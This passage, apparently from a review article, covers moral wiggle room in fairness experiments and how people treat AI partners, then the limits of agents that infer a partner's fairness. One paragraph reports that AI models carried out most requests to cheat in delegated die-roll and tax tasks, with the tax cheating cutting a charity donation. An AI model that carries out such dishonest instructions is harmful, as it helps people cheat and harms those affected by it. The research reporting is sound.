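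The officials pressed it in 275 of 300 decisions. The chance to stay ignorant also made no significant difference to their choices. When one firm had performed better and the other had offered more, officials chose the larger bribe 49 percent of the time with full information and 54 percent when they could avoid the information.

But these officials often acted unfairly even without an excuse. About half of the time they harmed the citizen knowingly, and doubling the harm did not stop them. The other players expected even worse, predicting that 85 percent of officials would take the larger bribe. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that where people expect corruption, taking a bribe does little damage to an official's self-respect, so the official hardly needs an excuse. The few who did stay ignorant took the larger bribe in 22 of their 25 decisions. With only 60 officials in each condition,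 the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, one below about 19 percentage points.

Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which people avoided payoff information to commit themselves to helping, as a friend might agree to a favor before asking how long it will take. They describe this behavior as rare and easily disrupted by small changes in wording or incentives.

### Is fairness between partners less fragile?

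Unlike strangers in a one-time gift exchange, working partners usually do each other favors, make promises and expect to meet again. Each of these could make it harder to treat the other unfairly.

The experiments by van der Weele and colleagues and by Regner disagree about whether an excuse makes people less likely to return a favor. If it doesn't, that may be because a debt to a particular person is harder to explain away than a general duty to share. But not everyone wants to return a favor. In Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, a kind act raised the amount the average student would pay for a $1 gain to the partner from 33 cents to at most 50. Strong altruists accounted for this increase, since moderate altruists, half of the group, did not tend to reward kindness.

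People can also use excuses to be selfish toward members of their own group. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which ignorance allowed people to be more selfish toward supporters of their own political party. An excuse may be more useful within a group because open selfishness would be harder to justify.

Promises look more effective. Fehr and Charness describe a trading game that Charness ran with Dufwenberg. One player decided whether to trust a second, who could then keep everything and earn 14, or share and earn 10. If she shared, the first player had a five-in-six chance of getting 12. Otherwise the goods were lost and the first player got nothing. A first player who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second player had kept everything or the goods had been lost. Despite this excuse, 79 percent of second players who had promised to share did so, compared with 33 percent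 of those who had made no promise.

Trustworthy people may be more willing to make promises, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of promises. In a related experiment, Ederer and Stremnitzer randomly varied how much the first player could reasonably expect. Higher expectations led to more sharing only among second players who had made a promise.

Repeated dealings can also make people less consistent. Carlsson and colleagues review research on moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel free to be selfish, and on moral cleansing, in which people try to make up for behaving badly. In one experiment they cite, people who had written about themselves in flattering words then gave less to charity than those who had used unflattering ones. Carlsson and colleagues spaced their observations far apart to avoid such effects, but working partners may make several decisions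 in a day. A partner who was generous this morning could be less generous this afternoon even though her preferences haven't changed.

People who expect future favors may also behave more consistently while revealing less about what they want. When a public goods game has a known number of rounds, contributions are often extremely low in the last one. Some players may have cooperated earlier only to keep others cooperating. Others may be conditional cooperators who stop because they expect everyone else to stop. An observer who saw only the earlier rounds would overestimate what both kinds of player would contribute in the last.

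## Do people treat an AI partner as an audience or as an excuse?

A partner can also be a machine. It can receive the money a person gives up, learn from her choices, carry them out, or watch her make them. People's reasons for being fair differ across these roles. A human partner may fill several roles at once, but researchers can study a machine in one role at a time.

### When a machine receives the money

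Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, compared how people treat AI agents and other humans in games where cooperation competes with self-interest, using nine experiments according to the abstract posted by the NOMIS Foundation. Participants cooperated less with the AI than with humans, but only when holding back served their own interests. Distrust can't explain the difference, because they expected the AI to cooperate as much as a human would. They also felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

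A fixed preference over outcomes could lead people to share less with a machine even if they are not using it as an excuse, because the money they share may go to nobody. Much depends on who gets the machine's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) read the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 left this out.

In their own experiment, 899 Americans each made 30 choices between two divisions of money, one of which was better for the person choosing. A third of them played a dictator game. The rest responded to a partner who had first made a kind or unkind move. The researchers varied who the partner was and who received its earnings:

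| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Choices to share | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Participants didn't know | 14.5% | About 0 |

A fixed preference for fairness between people would predict the fall to zero when no person benefits. The result also helps address an old worry about dictator games. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers* that people who give money to a computer may be confused, and that the same confusion could account for some giving to humans. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, only 3 to 5 percent chose to share when no person benefited and sharing did not increase the total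 payoff, so confusion probably explains little of the sharing in the first row.

The first two rows are harder to reconcile with a fixed preference. In both, another participant received the money, but people shared less when that participant was paid through a machine. This gap of about six percentage points is less certain than the larger ones, because each group had only about 150 people making choices. Another possible explanation is that, in the game with a first move, some people thought the person who collected the machine's earnings deserved less. That person had done nothing, while a human partner had personally been kind or unkind.

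The last row comes closest to moral wiggle room. People who didn't know where the money went shared about as little as those who knew that the machine kept it. Afterward, 42 percent of the people who didn't know said they believed nobody received the money. Of 150 other people who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, only 18 percent believed this. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people chose a convenient belief. However, participants stated their beliefs after making their choices, so they may have formed the belief later to justify keeping the money.

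*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, November 2026), a much larger experiment, suggests that having a human beneficiary may not protect a machine from unfair treatment. Americans in groups of three played ten rounds of dividing 12 points, and any two of them had to agree to make a deal. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

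Among the 2,234 participants in the analysis, those with an AI label earned about 18 percent less in mixed groups (£0.73 per round compared with £0.88). When players with a human label faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players with an AI label also earned less in deals that all three players accepted.

Half of the groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and the other half read that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.16 per round in the first case and £0.15 in the second. The data are consistent with a small difference between the two descriptions, but not with one close to the jump that von Schenk and colleagues found when a person benefited. Perhaps reading that someone has delegated a decision is a weaker reminder than reading who will be paid.

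Bargaining also differs from a dictator game because a low offer may be a guess about what the other player will accept. Godazgar and colleagues can't separate such guesses from a belief that AI deserves less. They also lost nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group, and don't report whether dropout rates differed between the two labels.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a result similar to theirs from five games in which an AI sometimes decided for the partner, either because the partner had delegated the decision or because of a random draw. In all five, people responded to the AI's involvement with choices that lowered payoffs.

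Whether people treat an AI partner as an excuse may also depend on their culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, by Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, compared 600 people in Japan who played two of the earlier games with 604 Americans from the previous research. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

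### When a person's choices train an AI

People who know that a machine is learning from them have a new reason to act fairly, or at least to demand fairness, because they can influence what it does later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Accepting an offer gave them a chance at 5 percent of its value as a bonus, so rejecting an unfair offer of $3 or less cost them at most 15 cents.

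In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers than the 103 people in the control group. The reported statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

These participants might have hoped to get better offers from the AI later. So in a second experiment, some people trained an AI that only others would meet. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who would meet the AI themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Whether the current offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference in either experiment.

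One flaw in the design is that only the people training an AI saw a picture of a webcam, along with a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer. Drawings of eyes have little or no effect on generosity, but a webcam next to a message about data collection is a more believable sign of being watched. Some of these participants may have rejected low offers because they felt observed, rather than to teach the AI.

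Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When they invited people back and told them their responses would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still responded differently. Treiman and colleagues describe this as a habit, so switching off the training won't necessarily restore someone's usual behavior.

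Suppose a person would normally accept $3, but rejects it to teach an AI that $3 is too little. If the AI treats her rejection as her normal behavior, it will wrongly predict that she would refuse $3 from anyone, even when no AI is learning from her choices.

People don't always train an AI in the way that would earn them the most. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers instead of making them. Accepting a low offer paid more than rejecting it, and it also taught the AI to accept low offers, which would benefit anyone who later made offers to that AI. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

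Rejecting an unfair offer punishes someone else's greed, which is not the same as giving up one's own advantage. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied the second case with 161 dictators in Frankfurt. Each made 30 choices between two divisions of money with the same recipient. An algorithm then used those choices to predict what the dictator would do in a new game, and its prediction determined part of both players' pay. The groups differed in whom else the training affected, and in whether chance could swap the players' positions:

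| What the dictator's training affected | Selfish choices | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Her own pair | 70% | 0.40 |
| Her own pair and a future pair | 71% | 0.34 |
| Both pairs, and she would earn half of what the future dictator got from the algorithm | 73% | 0.34 |
| Both pairs, and she might earn half of the future recipient's amount instead | 59% | 0.51 |
| Her own pair, but she might get the recipient's amount from the algorithm | 64% | 0.49 |

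Telling dictators that their choices would affect strangers in the future made no significant difference. But the first two groups had about 34 people each, so the experiment could have missed a change of up to about eight points. Dictators became clearly less selfish only in the fourth group, where they might be the recipients of the algorithm's future choice.

Some of that change is self-interest, since those dictators had a chance of receiving the recipient's share. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that a completely selfish person in the fourth group would appear to have a β of 0.1. If we extend their calculation, a dictator whose true β was 0.34 would appear to have a β of about 0.37. The estimate was 0.51, so the new incentive explains only a small part of the increase. In the fifth group, by contrast, the incentive alone would raise the apparent β from 0.40 to about 0.45, close to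 the estimated 0.49.

The results show that dictators' choices depend on what they could lose through the algorithm's training. They can't show whether people become fairer when an AI starts learning from them, because every dictator in the experiment trained the algorithm. Treiman and colleagues did compare training with no training, but their participants gave up a few cents to reject somebody else's unfair offer. Whether dictators would give more of their own money to train an AI to be fair remains unclear.

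### When a machine carries out the choice

In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, the machine was a delegate. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes would gain an extra 25 cents by lying. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do so:

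| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were nearly the same.

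Vague instructions seem to give people moral wiggle room. A person who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while one who turns a dial toward profit can leave the lying to the machine. But the 15 percent figure exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the "accuracy" end, counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, and people who chose at random among the three sets of examples would have been honest 33 percent of the time. Köbis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they analyzed the size of the reported rolls instead, which is better evidence that the vague interfaces increased cheating.

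Honesty first dropped from 95 to 75 percent when people wrote rules for the machine, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness can't explain this drop, since people who write a rule know what the machine will report. Something about handing over the task seems to make people less honest even when they must state the lie.

Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines are a better excuse than people by having 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI system. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, and participants did not request significantly more from the AI. In a similar study about taxes, where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants intended the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human 85.0 percent. So the excuse seems to come mainly from the kind of instruction. But no one used a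 dial to instruct a human, so the researchers can't rule out that vague instructions are especially tempting when given to a machine.

The bigger difference was in how often the delegates complied. Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI systems, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60 percent in the tax study and 95 percent in the die-roll study. Those models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a person who delegates to an AI that complies loses the check that a reluctant human would have provided.

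These experiments concern lying, and the die-roll version has no recipient. The closest precedent for sharing uses human delegates. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a modified dictator game by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose delegates who would give the least, and donations fell. As that paper's title indicates, delegation to machines can have the opposite effect, at least in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

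Other people may not accept the excuse. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measured what people consider appropriate when an AI system acts for someone in dictator and ultimatum games. Godazgar and colleagues cite it as evidence that people may judge an AI's offers as less appropriate even when the AI represents a person. If so, letting an AI make a stingy offer could damage a person's social image while still protecting her opinion of herself.

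### When a machine is watching

Older experiments suggest that a machine is a weaker audience than a person. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people performed worse when working with robots than with other humans, especially when the team shared its pay. They attribute this partly to a lack of social pressure from the robots and partly to a lack of altruism toward them. These effects are hard to separate because a robot teammate is both an observer and a beneficiary.

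An experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal comes closer to isolating the effect of being observed. Participants reported the results of coin tosses to either a machine or a person, and according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, they cheated about three times as much with the machine. People apparently find it easier to lie when no human receives the report, though that may not hold when other people can read the machine's records.

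More recent work shows that people do change their choices when they think an AI has predicted them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In its usual form, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a guaranteed reward. The box contains a larger prize only if a predictor expected her to take it alone. Her choice can't change what is already in the box, yet many people give up the guaranteed reward.

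In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave it up when the researchers said that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when the process was random. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference in a later study. In another set of scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. These studies suggest that some people will pay to match what they think an AI has predicted they will do, but they don't show whether an AI's prediction makes people fairer, because no one else's money was at stake.

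None of these experiments repeats the four classic manipulations with an AI partner. The nearest ones each lack an essential part:

| Manipulation | Nearest experiment with a machine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Von Schenk and colleagues did not tell some people who received the machine's earnings | A free way to find out |
| Exit option | Köbis and colleagues let people choose whether to delegate | A chance to pay to leave before a recipient learns of the game |
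| Taking option | Karpus and colleagues let people exploit a cooperative AI | The same game with and without the option to take |
| Observation | Cohn and colleagues had people report coin tosses to a machine or a person | A decision about sharing money |

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments with machine partners, so closer tests may exist. An exit option would be especially informative because it could show whose opinion people care about. If a dictator paid a dollar to leave a game in which nobody received the machine's earnings, she might be protecting her self-image or reacting to the machine as if it were a person, but she could not be avoiding a real person's disappointment. If dictators paid to leave only when someone behind the machine would learn what they had done, they would be concerned with that person's opinion.

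## What goes wrong when an agent assumes that its partner's fairness is fixed?

A designer can give an AI agent a social preference of its own, or build an agent that attributes one to a human partner. Both approaches use the same formulas, but the evidence about moral wiggle room casts doubt only on the second, because the designer determines how stable the agent's own preference is. A human partner's β is an estimate, and it helps the agent only if she keeps acting as it implies when the setting changes.

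Hughes, Leibo and colleagues built Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion into agents that learned by trial and error in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In one game, five agents earned points by picking apples, which grew only if somebody left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Selfish agents failed to cooperate. When all five agents lost points for being ahead of the others, two of them regularly cleaned. In another game, picking too many apples destroyed the supply, and a single agent that lost points for being behind could protect it by fining the others.

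Hughes and colleagues cite human giving in dictator games as evidence for the formula. They also built small dictator games, in which agents that disliked being ahead gave away apples, leaving fewer for themselves. But they chose the α and β that produced the most cooperation rather than those that best matched people. The agents that disliked being ahead were also easy to exploit, so nearly the whole group had to share the trait.

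In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a social value orientation (SVO), expressed as an angle from 0° for an agent that wants all the reward for itself to 90° for one that wants it all to go to others. An agent lost points when the actual division of rewards differed from its preferred angle. In a version of the cleaning game, populations with varied SVOs averaging 75° earned about 1,939 points per game, while populations of only 90° agents earned about 564. In a harvesting game, the populations of only 90° agents did better.

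Neither study involved human partners, so whether people share less when nobody is watching doesn't affect whether these agents cooperate with one another. It matters when an agent uses the same kind of formula to predict a person.

### Estimating the fairness of drivers

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, attributed an SVO to human drivers. A driver with an SVO angle of φ maximizes

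cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

At 0° she cares only about her own progress, and at 45° she weighs both drivers equally. The algorithm predicts her path for many values of φ and keeps the value that best matches what she does. The researchers tested it on recordings of 92 merges on a California highway, US 101. They compared its errors with those of a simple model in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles:

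| Assumption about the drivers | Prediction error (simple model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Both are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each has one fixed SVO, the best fit for that merge | 0.821 |
| Each has an SVO that the algorithm keeps re-estimating | 0.753 |

A fixed SVO accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the selfish model. But the researchers held the SVO constant only within a single merge, and they chose the value that best fitted that whole merge. A value estimated from the same driver's trip the day before would probably predict the merge less accurately.

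In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, a driver first looks selfish and leaves no gap. A few seconds later she drops back and looks prosocial, and once the other car is in, she closes the gap and looks selfish again. Her values can't have changed twice in a few seconds, so the estimate of her selfishness must reflect her current behavior. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others. Since most people sometimes merge and sometimes let others in, this difference probably comes from the drivers' position on the road and not from their character.

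### A transfer test

Re-estimation helps on a highway because the car gets new evidence many times a second. But an agent that must predict a partner's first choice in a new setting has only her choices in old settings to go on. List's taking games show how badly such a prediction can fail if an agent learns from choices in the baseline game and must then predict choices in the games with a taking option.

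In the baseline, 17 of List's 24 dictators gave a total of $32. Suppose an agent knows exactly which options each new game adds, and assumes that the dictators' preferences are fixed and have a single peak. It should expect the 17 givers to make the same gifts again, but each of the other seven might take money, up to the limit. If the limit is $1, they can take at most $7 in total, so the mean transfer should be at least $25 ÷ 24, or about $1.04. If the limit is $5, they can take at most $35, so the mean should be at least −$3 ÷ 24, or about −$0.13.

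| | May take $1 | May take $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if everyone is selfish | −$1.00 | −$5.00 |
| Prediction from fixed preferences | $1.04 | −$0.13 |
| Observed mean transfer | $0.33 | −$2.48 |

The fixed model did better than the assumption of selfishness in both games, though only barely when dictators could take $5. It overestimated the mean by $0.71 in the $1 game and by $2.35 in the $5 game. Its predictions were already the lowest it could make, because they assumed that every non-giver takes as much as possible. If the mean in the $1 game was $0.09, as Drouvelis reports, the model overestimated it by even more.

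List used different people in each treatment, so the baseline group may have been unusually generous, but this is unlikely. If givers gave the same average amount in every treatment, the observed means would require 54 percent of dictators in the $1 game and 63 percent in the $5 game to be non-givers, compared with 29 percent in the baseline. If the true share were 54 percent, a group of 24 would include seven or fewer non-givers only about 1 percent of the time.

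The agent's errors look worse when counted person by person. It would expect everyone who gave at baseline to keep giving. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of those givers would have stopped in the $1 game, and at least 86 percent in the $5 game.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. If it had learned about these students from the $5 game, it would have classed nine in ten as people who don't share, and badly underestimated their sharing in the baseline.

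### The same gift from two motives

In the transfer test, the agent goes wrong because it treats every gift as a sign of concern for the recipient. A small extension of the Fehr–Schmidt formula shows why it can't do better with the same data. Suppose that a dictator who is ahead of the recipient has the utility

U = money − (β + ρq) × lead

Here q is the probability that the recipient will learn what she did, and ρ (rho) is how much she minds looking unfair for each dollar of her lead. In a standard $10 game she splits equally if β + ρq is above 0.5. Now compare two dictators:

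| Situation | β = 0.6, ρ = 0 | β = 0.3, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient will know (q = 1) | Gives $5 | Gives $5 |
| The recipient will never know (q = 0) | Gives $5 | Keeps $10 |
| She can take $9 and leave quietly | Stays and gives $5 | Leaves |

As long as the recipient always knows, the agent learns only the sum of β and ρ, which is 0.6 for both women. More observations of this kind wouldn't help it tell the women apart. Varying the payoffs wouldn't help either, because β and ρ multiply the same lead in every game. The agent needs to see how the women choose when q changes.

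The exit experiment changed q, and the results suggest that both kinds of dictator are common. Of the 43 people who planned to give in the standard game, 17 left. An agent that had seen someone plan a gift should therefore have put the chance of her leaving at about 40 percent, whereas an agent that assumed a fixed β would have put it at zero. With only 43 people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 26 to 54 percent.

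Only 3 of the 18 people who had planned to give nothing chose to leave. If that difference is real, people who look fair are the most likely to do something a fair person wouldn't. Dana and colleagues suggest that those who appear most generous may also be the most eager to avoid being asked. But chance alone would produce a difference this large about 13 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

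### What could she have done instead?

Reward inference means working out what someone values from what she does, and the answer depends on which options the agent thinks she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. An agent could make the same mistake about a dictator who took $6 without noticing the button that would have shown what the recipient got.

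Suppose an agent sees a dictator with $10 and a recipient with $5, and the dictator does nothing. The agent thinks that her β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.6. Like most systems of this kind, it assumes that people usually but not always choose what they like best, with the probability of each option proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. It then reaches opposite conclusions depending on what it believes she could have done:

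| Options the agent thinks she had | Chance of doing nothing if β = 0.25 | Chance of doing nothing if β = 0.6 | Resulting probability that β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or give $2.50 | 78% | 38% | 33% |
| Do nothing, give $2.50 or take $5 | 7% | 33% | 82% |

If she could only have given, doing nothing looks selfish. If she could have taken $5, it looks like restraint.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in simple grid worlds, where a robot learned what a person wanted from the routes she took. The damage varied greatly and was worst when the robot wrongly believed that the person could have taken the best route and also overlooked some of the routes she did have. In extreme cases, her choice looked like the worst one available, and the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

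They also proved that under certain symmetry conditions, the helpful and harmful errors cancel out on average. But the proof assumes that a person would make the same choice whichever set of options she faced. Many dictators in the taking games apparently did not, so designers can't rely on the result here.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming the person had too many options, or check with the person. But assuming too many can mislead an agent about fairness. If the dictator in the table could not have taken anything, an agent that thinks she could have will wrongly credit her with restraint. Checking is safer, though it interrupts her. Even a correct list of options isn't enough, because the agent in the transfer test knew every option and still failed.

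### Why more data can't settle what she wants

Suppose that an agent has watched its partner for so long, in so many settings, that it can predict her perfectly. She gives $5 whenever the recipient will know and nothing otherwise. At least three accounts of her fit equally well:

| What she wants | Where she goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Fair outcomes | She gives in to temptation when nobody will know |
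| Money | She gives in to pressure when somebody will know |
| Money and a good reputation | Nowhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a set of goals plus a "planner", the process (biases included) that turns those goals into actions. For any behavior and any set of goals, there is a planner that turns those goals into that behavior, because one possible planner produces the behavior whatever the goals are.

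Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of a person's behavior doesn't help the agent. One of the simplest accounts is that her only goal is to do exactly what she does, which fits her behavior perfectly but doesn't show the agent how to help her. Another account reverses all of her goals and assumes that she acts against the reversed goals. It predicts the same behavior and is barely more complicated. This part of the argument is less certain than the one-line proof, because the simplicity of an account depends on the programming language used to express it, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

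This position can be reconciled with Capraro and colleagues' view that no outcome-based preference can explain the experiments, even if people reason imperfectly or follow another rule, such as minimizing regret. Some planner could make a fixed taste for equal outcomes fit the taking games, but it would have to be something like "pursue equality unless the rules allow taking". The social norm would then count as one of the partner's mistakes rather than one of the partner's goals.

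The theorem limits what an agent can learn about what is good for a person, but not how well it can predict what she will do. Her private choices can reveal that her giving depends on who will know, but not whether that dependence is a weakness or part of what she wants. To tell which it is, an agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which its designers must supply. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions.

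### Adding the missing motives

A designer can add terms for norms, image or other motives to improve predictions, but this makes the formula more complex. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 526 formulas for outcome-based preferences on the choices of 73 people, who repeatedly chose between two ways to divide points with a partner. The Fehr–Schmidt formula ranked 292nd. The best formula had seven parameters, including separate ones for altruism and for dislike of being ahead.

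Stanley and colleagues warn that when a model leaves out a motive, the effects of that motive show up in its other parameters, and the estimates can be "stable but conceptually misleading". Without a term for altruism, for example, concern for others looks like dislike of inequality. The warning applies to their own model too, because they deliberately left out reputation and norms. Their participants knew that they might meet the same partner again, which the researchers acknowledge may have made many of them more cooperative. Some of what looks like a preference over outcomes may therefore be concern for reputation.

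Formulas with more parameters tend to be harder to fit to one person. Stanley and colleagues simulated people with known parameters, gave each 60 choices, and checked how well they could recover the parameters. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.97 for the best one-parameter formula, 0.63 for the best seven-parameter formula and 0.44 for the best nine-parameter one. Seven parameters did better than six, so the choice of terms matters as well as their number. In the seven-parameter formula, the correlation for dislike of being ahead, which corresponds most closely to β, was 0.60.

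Many partners will never provide sixty clean choices. An agent could start from the average sensitivity to image in a population and adjust that estimate slowly for each person, but someone must first measure the average in settings where the audience varies. A model with norms also requires data on how appropriate people find each action in each new setting. Krupka and Weber paid panels of raters for these judgments, which is practical for a few laboratory games but not for an agent that constantly enters new situations.

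### Working backward from social situations

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, may offer a cheaper way to account for the situation. Inverse planning means working backward from an action to the goals and circumstances that would make it sensible. Most such models weigh what a person wants against the physical effort of getting it. Chen and colleagues add a social cost:

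cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how exposed or vulnerable an action makes people to each other. I is how close their relationship is, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Krupka and Weber's formula.) If biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and γ is 1, near-strangers with an I of 0.1 feel about 3.6 units of discomfort, while close friends with an I of 0.9 feel only 0.4.

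An observer who sees two people share a burrito can infer that they are probably close. The inference is weaker if the food truck was about to close and had only one burrito left, because they then had little choice. A language model lists the alternatives the people might have had and scores each for effort and risk, so nobody has to specify them by hand. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured what people inferred from short stories about desires, surroundings and relationships.

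The same method could treat an audience as part of the situation. In the formula with ρ, being seen lowers the utility of a large lead, just as a distant relationship lowers the utility of sharing a burrito. An agent inferring motives from a public gift would then attribute the gift partly to β and partly to ρ, instead of entirely to β. Andreoni and Bernheim's model of dictators who want to look fair could provide a more realistic image term.

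Chen and colleagues tested whether the model agrees with people's judgments about characters in stories, but a model could do that and still be wrong about real people. In Stanley and colleagues' experiment, participants at first expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but the choices showed the opposite. An agent that imitates human judgment may copy such mistakes. Even with a perfect formula, an agent can't separate β from ρ if it has only seen its partner act in public.

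### Training and testing in more settings

More varied data directly addresses that problem. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes agents built on language models and tuned on several games at once, which reduces the risk that they learn the quirks of one game. The researchers tested how well the agents predicted people's choices in other games, including new three-player games that the language model could not have seen in training. They based the agents' instructions on a theory of social preferences, and found that instructions not based on theory had pitfalls.

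In all of these games, people weigh their own money against other people's. The games are a good test of whether predictions transfer to new payoffs, but not of whether they transfer to new audiences. Similarly, McKee and colleagues found that agents trained in varied populations learned more general strategies than agents trained among copies of themselves, but only the other agents' preferences varied, not the audience.

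An agent will find it hard to collect data on how its partner behaves unobserved, because an agent that records her choices is itself a possible observer. Recording her secretly would solve this statistical problem but violate her privacy. If she is told, she may act differently, as people in Treiman and colleagues' experiments did when they knew their behavior would train an AI. A more practical approach is to run an experiment in which volunteers make some choices in public and others through a double-blind procedure. This would show how much people differ in ρ, but not the value of ρ for any particular partner.

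Testing a model on unseen settings takes less effort, and designers could do it now. It can't repair the model, but it can show when not to trust it. Testers usually hide a random fifth of someone's choices and see whether the model predicts them. If all the choices were public, a model that confuses β with ρ could get a nearly perfect score. To expose the error, testers must hide a whole setting, such as every choice with an exit option. They should also follow the same people across settings, which List did not do, and compare the model with a simple rule such as "she will do what she did last time", which did fairly well in the ten-day study of willful ignorance.

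### Becoming less certain when the setting changes

An agent that can't learn ρ can at least treat it as unknown. Suppose it has seen its partner split $10 equally in public. It then knows that her β and ρ add up to at least 0.5, but her β alone could be anything from 0 to almost 1. The agent should therefore predict a private choice with much less confidence than another public one.

In List's games, an agent that admitted it didn't know whether dictators would give would have made better forecasts than one that assumed the baseline rate still held. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. An agent that used the baseline rate and predicted a 71 percent chance that each dictator would give would have scored 0.36 when dictators could take $1 and 0.46 when they could take $5. An agent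 that always predicted 50 percent would have scored 0.25 in both games.

*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate model of each partner and estimates how much to trust each model. That estimate depends on how well the model has predicted the partner's responses, not on how well the partner treats the agent. The agent can therefore be as confident in its model of a partner who reliably refuses to cooperate as in its model of one who always cooperates.

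This design would stop an agent from relying equally on its models of an erratic partner and a steady one. But past accuracy is a poor predictor of future accuracy when the audience changes. If a partner had given in public a hundred times, the agent would be most confident in its model of her just before her first private choice. The agent would do better to track its confidence separately for each partner in each kind of setting, though each estimate would then rest on fewer observations.

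The agent also has to decide which changes in the setting matter. In studies of willful ignorance, even the screen layout and the default option sometimes changed how people behaved. An agent that became uncertain whenever anything changed would learn almost nothing useful, and one that kept asking its partner what she wanted would soon annoy her. The experiments suggest watching for changes in who will find out what she did, what other options she has, and whether she can see the consequences. This list will miss some changes that matter, but using it is much better than treating all settings as the same.

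### When a fixed model is good enough

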